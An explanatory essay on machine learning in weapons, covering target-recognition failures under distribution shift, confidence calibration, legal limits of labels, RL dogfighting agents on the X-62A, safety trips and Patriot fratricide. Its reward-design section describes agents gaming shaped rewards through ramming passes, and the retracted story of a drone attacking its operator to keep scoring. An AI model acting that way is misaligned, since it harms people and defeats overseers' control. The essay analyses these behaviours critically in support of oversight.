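*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as the case in which the data after deployment follow a different distribution from the training data:

$$P_{\text{use}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. The images may differ because of snow or a new camera, or some kinds of object may be more or less common. In either case, the average error from training no longer applies.

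A model relies on whatever features distinguished its training examples. From the side, a missile on its launcher is a long, thin shape with a long shadow, and a model can recognize it very well from those two features. From overhead, a missile standing upright for launch is a small circle, and both features are gone. Models trained on radar images have the same weakness. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) notes that a higher viewing angle shortens the vehicles' shadows in one radar dataset.

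A network can learn to recognise a target from features of its surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years researchers have measured progress with MSTAR, a public set of such pictures showing ten military vehicles. A modern network correctly names the vehicle in 99.1 per cent of the pictures. Shaya blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and then trained and tested the network again. It still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent. The training and test pictures share the same surroundings, so the network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

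A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, shows forty types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. A network that Shaya trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8 per cent on new pictures from those scenes and 22.8 per cent on pictures from the other three. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been lowering accuracy. Most of the loss remained even when the pictures showed little except the vehicle, which suggests that the network had also learned features of the vehicles that held only in the original scenes.

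Shaya measured the effect of angle separately, which the Air Force test did not do. The network scored 83 to 89 per cent at the angles used in training. It averaged 57 per cent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. The last figure's similarity to Simpson's means little, because naming one of forty vehicles is a different task from finding missiles. The steady decline is the more useful result. Training on two or three angles instead of one did not help when the total number of pictures stayed the same, because there were then fewer pictures of each angle.

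### The pictures that armed forces do not have

Developers of driverless cars address this problem by collecting more pictures, but armed forces often can't. As Defense One points out, pedestrians are much easier to film from many angles than Russian or Chinese missiles, and a military archive may hold a lot of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes "brittle" models to this kind of imbalance, in which one vantage point dominates the training data.

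Gaps in training data can do more harm when they affect only some vehicle types. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had training pictures of most vehicle types at the test angle but none of a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised the missing types only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had no pictures of any type at that angle. It mostly mistook the missing types for ones in its training pictures from that angle.

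In a weapon, it matters whether such errors mistake civilian objects for military ones or the reverse. The combat footage from Ukraine would probably cover tractors and ambulances poorly. If video models behave like Shaya's radar network, they would tend to classify these as military vehicles. This is an inference from radar to video, but a developer could test it with little effort before giving such a model to anyone.

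Detectors also tend to do worse in towns. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), funded by the US Army's research laboratory, trained three kinds of vehicle detector on three collections of real aerial photographs and tested all nine combinations on artificial aerial images. Urban scenes were a weakness in all nine and industrial scenes in seven, although a weakness meant only a score more than one percentage point below the detector's overall result. The researchers describe one of the three collections as having too many sunny urban scenes, so a shortage of urban pictures can't be the whole explanation, and dense clutter is probably difficult in itself.

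The remedy they tried needed fairly little new data. Adding about 2,000 real photographs of each weak kind of scene improved eight of the nine detectors, by up to 13 percentage points. Adding the same number of arbitrary pictures made two of the three kinds of detector worse in most scenes. The tests used artificial images, so the gains may be smaller in a real town. Still, the result suggests that developers who know where a model will operate can reduce its weaknesses there.

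### What a confidence score measures

The low accuracy was not what worried Simpson most. The program was also "confidently wrong". A model's confidence is a number that its last layer computes, usually with a function known as softmax. This takes the raw output $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts it into a score

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so that all the scores are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a model has three classes, missile launcher, lorry and building, and the camera passes over a grain silo. If the raw outputs are 3, 0 and 0, the score for "missile launcher" is 20.1 divided by 22.1, or 0.91. There is no class for silos, and the score reflects only how far one class is ahead of the other two. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), such scores obey the basic rules of probability, but nothing guarantees that they are right as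 often as they suggest.

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. In the example given by *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection under changed conditions, predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80 per cent of the time. In general:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

On the simplest reading of Simpson's figures, the program's confidence score was 0.90 but it was right only 25 per cent of the time, a gap of 65 points. A program that gave every object a score of 0.25 and was right a quarter of the time would be perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate to be of much use. Still, a drone with an attack threshold of 0.9 would never strike on those scores, whereas most of the Air Force program's mistakes would have met the threshold.

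Engineers can correct the scores after training, but they normally use examples from the same source as the training data. The correction often fails under distribution shift, and the survey notes that the scores may then be too high or too low. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment on predicting danger from camera images. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a model's ability to rank dangerous cases above safe ones fell from 0.94 to between 0.68 and 0.77 in four altered conditions, including darkness and blur. When used to tell altered inputs from normal ones, the model's confidence score reached at most 0.54. A separate program for spotting unusual inputs did much better, so a system can warn of such inputs if it relies on something other than the confidence score.

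Detectors can avoid overconfidence, though. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors for driverless cars and found that the fast YOLO family kept its average calibration error at or below 0.03 in rain, fog, snow and darkness. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, had an error of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. Rain is a milder change than a new sensor at a new angle, so YOLO's result may not carry over to a case like Simpson's.

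Good calibration also doesn't make a detector detect objects better. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on earlier work to show that engineers can correct the confidence scores while fog still reduces the detector's performance. Calibration would still be useful in a weapon, because a correctly low score can stop an attack.

### Whether newer detectors do better

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) studied landmine detection using real photographs. They trained 35 versions of current detectors on Italian pictures of replica mines lying on the ground, then tested them in Italy and the United States. All 35 did worse in the United States. On a standard score that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, the best detector in Italy fell from 0.908 to 0.470. RF-DETR-Large held up best, falling from 0.880 to 0.799. A buyer who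 had seen only the Italian results would have chosen the wrong detector. Picking the largest model wouldn't have reliably helped, because larger versions within a family often held up no better than smaller ones.

Many of the detectors missed mines more often than they raised false alarms. In a weapon, missing a target would be less dangerous for civilians than a false alarm, but nobody can count on a detector failing that way. For the detector that had performed best in Italy, the share of detections that were real mines also fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

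Labeling errors can also distort such figures. In the same work, the original labels for the American pictures swapped the two types of mine. Correcting them raised one detector family's average score on those pictures by about 25 points, so the effect of the labeling error had been mistaken for distribution shift.

Vehicle detectors can also perform poorly in places they were not trained on. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on aerial photographs of New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah, where they scored 53 to 63 per cent. Using Utah pictures labelled only "vehicle" or "no vehicle" raised the scores to between 69 and 75 per cent. General-purpose detectors not trained on either place scored 9 to 18 per cent.

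The test in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) came closest to combat. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO ran an off-the-shelf model on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. The sample is small, and nobody had trained the model for this task. But its accuracy varied widely even within one war, and an average across the three videos would have hidden the poor result on the second.

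Distribution shift therefore remains a problem in 2026, though its size varies greatly between models and places. Training on local data reduces it. Choosing a more robust detector also helps, provided the candidates have been tested in places their training data didn't cover.

An enemy can also cause this failure on purpose. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on protecting aerial detectors, reports that people can fool them fairly easily and that researchers have paid too little attention to defences. In Air Force Times, Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, calls autonomous targeting effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Unlike bad weather, an opponent who learns a model's weaknesses will keep exploiting them, so the error rate may be higher in combat than on a test range.

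### The same model on a front line and in a town

A model can be mostly right in one place and mostly wrong in another even if its error rates stay exactly the same. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. If π is the proportion of vehicles that are targets, the proportion of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.02\,(1-\pi)}$$

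On a front line, 100 of 1,000 vehicles might be targets. The detector flags 95 of them and 18 other vehicles, so about 84 per cent of its flags are correct. In a town, there might be only 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles. The detector then flags about 29 vehicles, and about a third of those are targets. The last row of the table adds a modest distribution shift that doubles the rate of wrong flags in the town to 4 per cent.

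| Place | Targets among 1,000 vehicles | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| Town | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Town, with twice the rate of wrong flags | 10 | 9.5 | 39.6 | 19% |

The first two rows have almost the same number of wrong flags, but the military gain is only a tenth as large in the town, and proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against that gain. The wrong flags probably also differ in kind, since many near the front may be wrecks and abandoned cars, while most vehicles in a town have drivers. An armed force could reasonably accept this detector for the front line but refuse to let it attack anything in the town.

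The detector's calibration also fails in the town. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a target falls from 84 per cent to 32 per cent, although the detector processes each vehicle as before. To restore the 84 per cent figure, engineers would have to cut the share of non-targets wrongly flagged from 2 per cent to about 0.18 per cent. Raising the threshold might achieve that, but the detector would then miss more of the ten targets. A commander therefore needs to know the model's error rates in similar surroundings and roughly how many targets are there, and the manufacturer cannot supply the second figure.

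### What a label cannot settle

An attack can be unlawful even if the weapon labels its target correctly. To test civilian detectors on military scenes, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one class, "vehicle". That was sensible for comparing detectors, but a weapon using this label could not distinguish a bus from a tank, even if it labelled every object correctly.

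Finer labels help only up to a point, because whether an attack is legal also depends on what people are doing and whether they can still fight. Engineers could add a label for raised hands or a white flag if they found enough examples. But soldiers also raise their hands to wave, and a crew inside a closed vehicle may have no visible way to surrender. Injury is also hard to label, because a man lying still in a ditch may be asleep, taking aim or dying.

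Civilian status is the hardest of the three to recognize because it often isn't visible. A man with a rifle in a pickup truck may be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding his animals. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so whether he may be attacked depends on what he is doing and for whom. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Attackers can apply this rule only if they notice the doubt, and a confidence score that stays at 0.9 when the model is usually wrong hides it from them.

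There is sometimes a reason to hold fire on a lawful target. Wood and Rebera recall the "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier has in his sights an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun. They argue that a targeting system may correctly identify the enemy as a combatant but miss everything that would make a person hesitate, because nobody can train it on every factor that might matter.

### Comparing models with soldiers

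Soldiers misidentify people too. They fire on civilians and on their own side when tired, frightened or badly informed, and they can't see into a closed vehicle either. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a model should have to be perfect. Wood and Rebera accept that such systems may be more reliable than humans at some tasks, though a machine can never take responsibility for the result. If a model really did attack fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same circumstances, more people would die if militaries refused to use it. Whether any model does so would have to be tested, and the scores above can't settle it because they only compare models with other models.

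A single accuracy figure would not settle the question either. A soldier might catch only 80 per cent of targets but wrongly flag just 1 per cent of other vehicles. In the town, the soldier would flag 8 targets and about 10 civilian vehicles, while the detector would flag 9.5 targets and about 20 civilian vehicles. Their accuracy would be nearly the same, with the soldier classifying 98.8 per cent of all vehicles correctly and the detector 98.0 per cent, but the detector would endanger twice as many civilians.

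A fair trial would therefore report missed targets and wrongful attacks separately. Soldiers and the model would face the same scenes, with a realistic proportion of targets, in places and weather absent from the training data. Soldiers would need the options they have in the field, such as waiting, looking again or asking a nearby unit. They would also need to face some of the same pressure, because a rested volunteer at a desk will outperform an exhausted soldier under fire. The trial should also include soldiers who check a model's suggestions, since an army that rejects full autonomy may still use the software.

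Researchers would also have to look at how the errors cluster. Soldiers who each misjudge one vehicle in fifty will mostly misjudge different ones, whereas drones with the same frozen model share its faults. If the model labels a certain type of ambulance as a troop carrier, every drone in the fleet may attack that type until somebody notices.

Trials can only approximate war, so the comparison would also need records of the mistakes soldiers make in combat. Those records would have to show who was in each vehicle, including vehicles nobody attacked, which armed forces have little reason to investigate. Even the records of actual strikes may be getting worse. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent, and cut the team that assesses civilian casualties at Central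 Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one.

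## Fighter aircraft flown by reinforcement learning: the X-62A

Machine learning can also fly the aircraft that carries a weapon. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Programs trained by machine learning, called agents, have flown it over California since December 2022. The first flights were mainly for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. DARPA chose dogfighting, combat between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem because pilots have to master it before moving on to more complicated missions.

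### A 5–0 win in a simulator

ACE began with computer simulations. Eight teams entered agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s that ended in August 2020. DARPA (2020) reported that the winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" in five straight fights. Banger had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's agent, also won 5–0 against a graduate of that course.

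The rules of the simulator suited a computer. Nobody fired bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which is 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

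Winning under these rules depends largely on pointing the nose precisely, which favors a program that can correct its aim 50 times a second. A weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's aim "superhuman" (Aviation Today, 2020). He also cautioned that the simulation was far from real F-16 training, since Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. The 5–0 result is good evidence that a learned agent can outfly an expert in this game, but little evidence of how it would perform in a fight where it must first find its opponent with imperfect sensors.

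### How Lockheed Martin trained its agent

To train an agent by reinforcement learning, engineers have to choose a state, a set of actions and a reward. For Lockheed Martin's agent, the state was a list of numbers that included the aircraft's position, speed, angles and fuel, and the opponent's position, speed, angles and health. The actions were settings for the throttle and for the ailerons, elevator and rudder, the hinged surfaces that roll, pitch and turn an aircraft. The agent chose new settings 50 times per simulated second.

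The simulator itself rewarded only damage. A beginner that moves the controls at random will hardly ever get an opponent into a two-degree cone, so it would collect no reward and have nothing to learn from. The engineers therefore added smaller rewards and penalties for flying that usually leads to a good position, a technique called reward shaping. One penalty kept the agent away from the ground. At a height of $h$ feet it was

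$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\left[1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

which is practically zero at 1,500 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 at 1,000 feet. Other terms rewarded the agent for getting behind its opponent and penalised it for letting the opponent get behind it. Pilots advised on these terms, so the reward contained a good deal of human knowledge about dogfighting.

The finished agent consisted of three policies trained with different rewards and a fourth that switched between them ten times a second. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent, and the other two focused on shooting, one more cautiously than the other. Each of the three took up to a month to train. A single training run covered tens of thousands of fights, at first against easy scripted opponents and later against harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent. A fight that runs to the time limit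 contains 15,000 decisions, so 20,000 such fights would contain 300 million.

Pope and colleagues also found that the same trained agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose it on another. Their results differed by about one part in a million, probably because the processors round numbers differently, and the difference compounded as the agent made 50 decisions a second. The engineers solved the problem by cutting off the later decimal places during training. Even a frozen model may therefore behave differently on a different computer, so testers have to examine the model and the computer together.

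### A reward that leads to dangerous flying

Suppose the designers of a dogfighting agent choose this reward for each fight:

$$R = 10a - 10b - 100c$$

Here $a$ is the number of seconds for which the agent has its opponent in its sights, $b$ is the number of seconds for which the opponent has the agent in its sights, and $c$ is 1 if the aircraft collide and 0 if they don't. The formula looks sensible. During training the agent comes across two ways of fighting, with these invented results:

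| Way of fighting | Average $a$ | Average $b$ | Chance of a collision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working round behind the opponent | 4 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 39.9 |
| Repeated head-on passes | 9 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 65 |

Training will favour head-on passes, even though they destroy both aircraft in one fight out of twenty. The designers never wanted this, but they set the penalty for a collision equal to the reward for ten seconds of aiming, which is too small to outweigh what the passes gain on average.

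The designers could raise the penalty. At 1,000 points the head-on passes average 20 and the patient approach 39, so the agent will learn the patient approach. But at 50,000 points even the patient approach averages −10, and an agent that flies away and scores 0 does better. In this example only a penalty between roughly 600 and 40,000 produces an agent that fights without ramming. The designers can't calculate that range beforehand, because it depends on how often each way of fighting leads to a collision, which they can find out only by training the agent and watching it.

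Lockheed Martin's agent learned to attack head-on. According to Pope and colleagues, the reward for the two shooting policies did not depend on which way the opponent was facing, so they learned to attack from all sides. This helped the agent beat the weapons instructor, and its designers kept the behavior, which would have been much less welcome with people in both cockpits. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent that won all five simulated matches had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

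### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known story about a badly designed reward describes a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that scored points for destroying air defences and killed its operator for forbidding an attack. *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, published by IoT World Today, reports that in the second half of the story the drone lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

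Hamilton soon told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to The War Zone. Vice quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson, quoted by Task & Purpose, also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

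The outcome is plausible only if the imaginary drone may strike when it receives no message, as it may under human supervision. If it needs a person's approval for every strike, it gains nothing by killing the operator or destroying the tower, because it can then no longer receive approval. The simulation would also have to include the operator as something the drone can hit, and the drone would have to try such an attack during training and score more points afterwards. Designers can prevent this behaviour more dependably by requiring approval than by adjusting the penalty for killing the operator.

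### From the simulator to a real aircraft

In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* counts 12 test flights that month. The Air Force Research Laboratory says some of these were for a second programme that shared the aircraft, so not all 12 belong in ACE's total, which DefenseScoop (2024) gives as 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

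In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. The Washington Times reports that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won.

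Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off at any time, but Kohler reports that they did not need to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happened on the other flights or whether the aircraft's automatic protections ever took over. The developers also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or about 5,000 per flight, so the flights are better understood as a series of repairs and new trials than as repeated tests of one finished product.

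An agent can fail in the air after succeeding in a simulator because it has learned to exploit the simulator's version of physics. One remedy is to train it in many slightly different simulators. If ξ stands for the details that vary, such as the aircraft's weight or the delay before it responds, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy π in that version, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

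The real aircraft should then resemble something the agent has already met. Engineers call this domain randomisation.

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to dodge missiles in a project called Have Remy, according to Aerospace America. The agents began in simplified, randomised simulations, and the best moved on to more realistic simulators. At least five then flew against simulated missiles on about six flights. They mostly flew as the crews expected, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which made the crew float out of their seats. All the participants interviewed thought the method had worked, and skills learned in a simulator did carry over to a jet. However, an agent rewarded only for making missiles miss would have no reason to avoid such a manoeuvre for the crew's sake.

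*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a harder transfer. In the first real flights, the interceptor had trouble keeping a moving aircraft in its field of view, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the policy or the perception software was at fault. When they replaced the target with a virtual one whose position came from software, the policy made its interceptions. This suggests that it had learned to fly well enough but needed better information than the camera could provide. The real flights also differed from the simulator in two ways. The policy had trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but earlier flights had delivered it only 10 to 20 times a second. Every simulated engagement had also ended at the target, so the policy had not been trained for what happened afterward. In the air, the interceptor kept flying and sometimes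 turned violently to find the target again.

The X-62A's tests now include real sensors. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School used the aircraft with an infrared sensor pod, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's press release *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used information from an operational sensor to steer 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights. If the company's claim holds up, agents can fly an intercept without the perfect information that Heron's agent had in 2020, though an intercept is simpler than a dogfight.

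### What is learned and what is ordinary code

Only part of the software that flies the X-62A is learned. The agent chooses the manoeuvre, such as how hard to turn and how fast to roll. Ordinary flight-control software works out how far to move each control surface, and fixed limits can switch the agent off. The agent itself may be only partly learned, since Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one developer's account of its work on the aircraft, mentions reinforcement learning "where appropriate".

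A learned agent's performance can depend heavily on the aircraft's flight controller. *BVR Sim* (2026) reports simulated fights in which an agent trained only on the F-16 also flew four other aircraft. With a flight controller adjusted to each aircraft, the same learned policy won 80 per cent of its fights in the F-22 and 22 per cent in the F/A-18. With the F-16's controller settings, it won none of 960 fights in the F-22 and 2 per cent in the F/A-18. These are old results that survive only as totals, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the drop to zero is hard to attribute to chance. An armed force that moves a proven agent to a new aircraft should test it almost from scratch.

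The software is moving to other aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA intends to use these F-16s to develop agents for combat beyond visual range, and eventually to let one pilot direct a team of uncrewed aircraft. Programmes that should benefit include Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US Air Force's planned uncrewed companions for its fighters.

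*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes several uncrewed aircraft that were already flying or in development. They include Boeing's MQ-28 and the Kratos Valkyrie, which was first demonstrated in 2019 as a "loyal wingman" for crewed fighters and which its maker priced at 2 to 5 million dollars. China was upgrading its Wing Loong drones to rely less on remote operators. The paper also says that engineers had demonstrated unmanned versions of the F-16, which is misleading if it means the X-62A, because that aircraft flies with safety pilots on board. An uncrewed aircraft doesn't necessarily use control software trained by machine learning, and manufacturers are often vague about how much their aircraft can do without a human operator.

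### Limits that override the agent

The Test Pilot School doesn't have to trust the X-62A's agents very far, because the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s and uses no machine learning. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. If the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every one of their test flights as low risk.

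A safety trip also ends whatever the agent was doing, which would be awkward in combat. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler method. Their software constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest margin $h$ that would remain before the aircraft broke a limit determines how far the software intervenes:

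$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

where $u$ is the command that the aircraft carries out. Take β = 1 and measure $h$ in seconds. With three seconds to spare, λ is 0.05 and the agent has almost complete control. With one second to spare it is 0.37. If the agent then asks for 0.5 g, which would steepen a dive, and the backup manoeuvre calls for 3 g, the aircraft pulls about 1.4 g. With no margin left, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

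Singletary and colleagues tested this on the X-62A in September 2024. In 14 tests on five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break through limits on height, airspace and g-force. The software kept the aircraft above its floor and out of forbidden airspace, and the g-limits gave way only by fractions of a g. These are strong results, but a human was flying. The formula treats an agent's commands in the same way, though an agent may find combinations of commands that no pilot would try. The guarantee also rests on a simplified model of the aircraft that leaves out wind. Protection against collisions with other aircraft is still future work, so this software would not yet have prevented the crashes in the invented dogfight. (Singletary also runs a company that sells safety technology of this kind.)

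A safety layer can enforce only limits on numbers that the aircraft measures, such as its height or its distance from a border. It cannot enforce "Do not attack an airliner" unless another system has already identified the airliner correctly, which brings back every problem of target recognition. The law forbids attacking an enemy pilot who is parachuting from a burning aircraft, but a gun pass against that pilot at 15,000 feet and 4 g would break none of the layer's limits. The layer makes the flying safer but does not change how the decision to shoot is made.

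Armed forces can add their own operational limits. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tried out rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its user, according to Tinker Air Force Base. A commander could use such rules to confine an aircraft to a certain area or keep it away from a border. How well they work depends on how well the commander has foreseen the situation. An uncrewed aircraft also lacks the last part of the X-62A's protection, a safety pilot who can take over. It would have to rely on the backup manoeuvre, or on a radio link that an enemy may be jamming.

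### Whether uncrewed forces make war more likely

Even an aircraft that flies safely and hits only lawful targets could do harm by making wars easier to start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They worry that a government that loses machines instead of soldiers will face less opposition at home when it attacks, making it easier for a strong state to invade a weak one. They also expect more small clashes between equally strong states, each of which could grow into a larger war. Better technology makes these problems worse because it can replace more soldiers.

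Uncrewed forces could increase total deaths even if they made each war less deadly. If they halved the number of deaths in an average war, but wars became three times as frequent, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows the real figures. The paper relies on historical studies in which military dominance sometimes led to more low-intensity conflict and terrorism. A weaker state that can't kill the attacker's soldiers may well attack other people instead. But governments also avoid war because they fear defeat, expense and retaliation, and uncrewed aircraft remove none of these risks.

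Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend keeping a significant number of people on the battlefield alongside the machines. This is the hardest part of their case to accept, because a government would have to expose its soldiers to danger partly so that their possible deaths would restrain it, and few officers would want to explain that to a crew. They also propose that states disclose what their autonomous weapons can do and where they deploy them. That would not require putting soldiers in danger, though military secrecy is an obstacle.

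There is also a serious case that uncrewed fighters could make war less likely. DARPA describes the capabilities it wants as "war-deterring". A threat to defend an ally is more believable when carrying it out does not mean losing hundreds of pilots, and an attacker who expects a fast, cheap defence has less to gain from a surprise attack. A country can also find it easier to hold back after an incident if its aircraft had no crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the incident also gives some support to the view that uncrewed aircraft make conflict more likely, since Iran may have been more willing to fire because nobody was on board.

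Speed creates a danger even if neither government wants a fight. Uncrewed aircraft might be patrolling both sides of a disputed border when one turns to avoid a storm and its nose swings towards an aircraft on the other side. That aircraft has learned from thousands of simulated dogfights to turn towards anything that points at it. The first aircraft responds in the same way, and within seconds each has the other in its sights. A human controller who needs half a minute to understand what is happening will be too late to intervene. Every fight in training began with an enemy, and the reward contained no penalty for starting a war, so training gave neither agent a reason to learn that flying home might be the best move.

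Crewed patrols can also start a fight by accident, and frightened pilots may shoot first to save their own lives. An uncrewed aircraft can wait until someone fires at it, because only money is at risk. Whether it waits depends on its commanders' orders and the limits built into its software. A rule that keeps it 20 miles from the border, or stops it from firing until a person approves, would prevent the clash in the example. Commanders who expect the other side to shoot first will be tempted to remove both rules.

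## Human approval of targets chosen by software: Patriot in 2003 and Lavender in Gaza

Requiring a person to approve every strike reduces the danger of faulty recommendations only if that person can recognise them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two aircraft from their own side. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers rather than a learned model, so the accidents show how approval can fail even when someone could have read every rule.

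### A minute to decide

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

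Engineers had based the criteria for this symbol on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet them. According to the inquiry, they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew were less likely to catch the mistake because their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms.

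Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, according to the inquiry, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The crew themselves had little reason to doubt the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its own crew didn't know about. (The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.)

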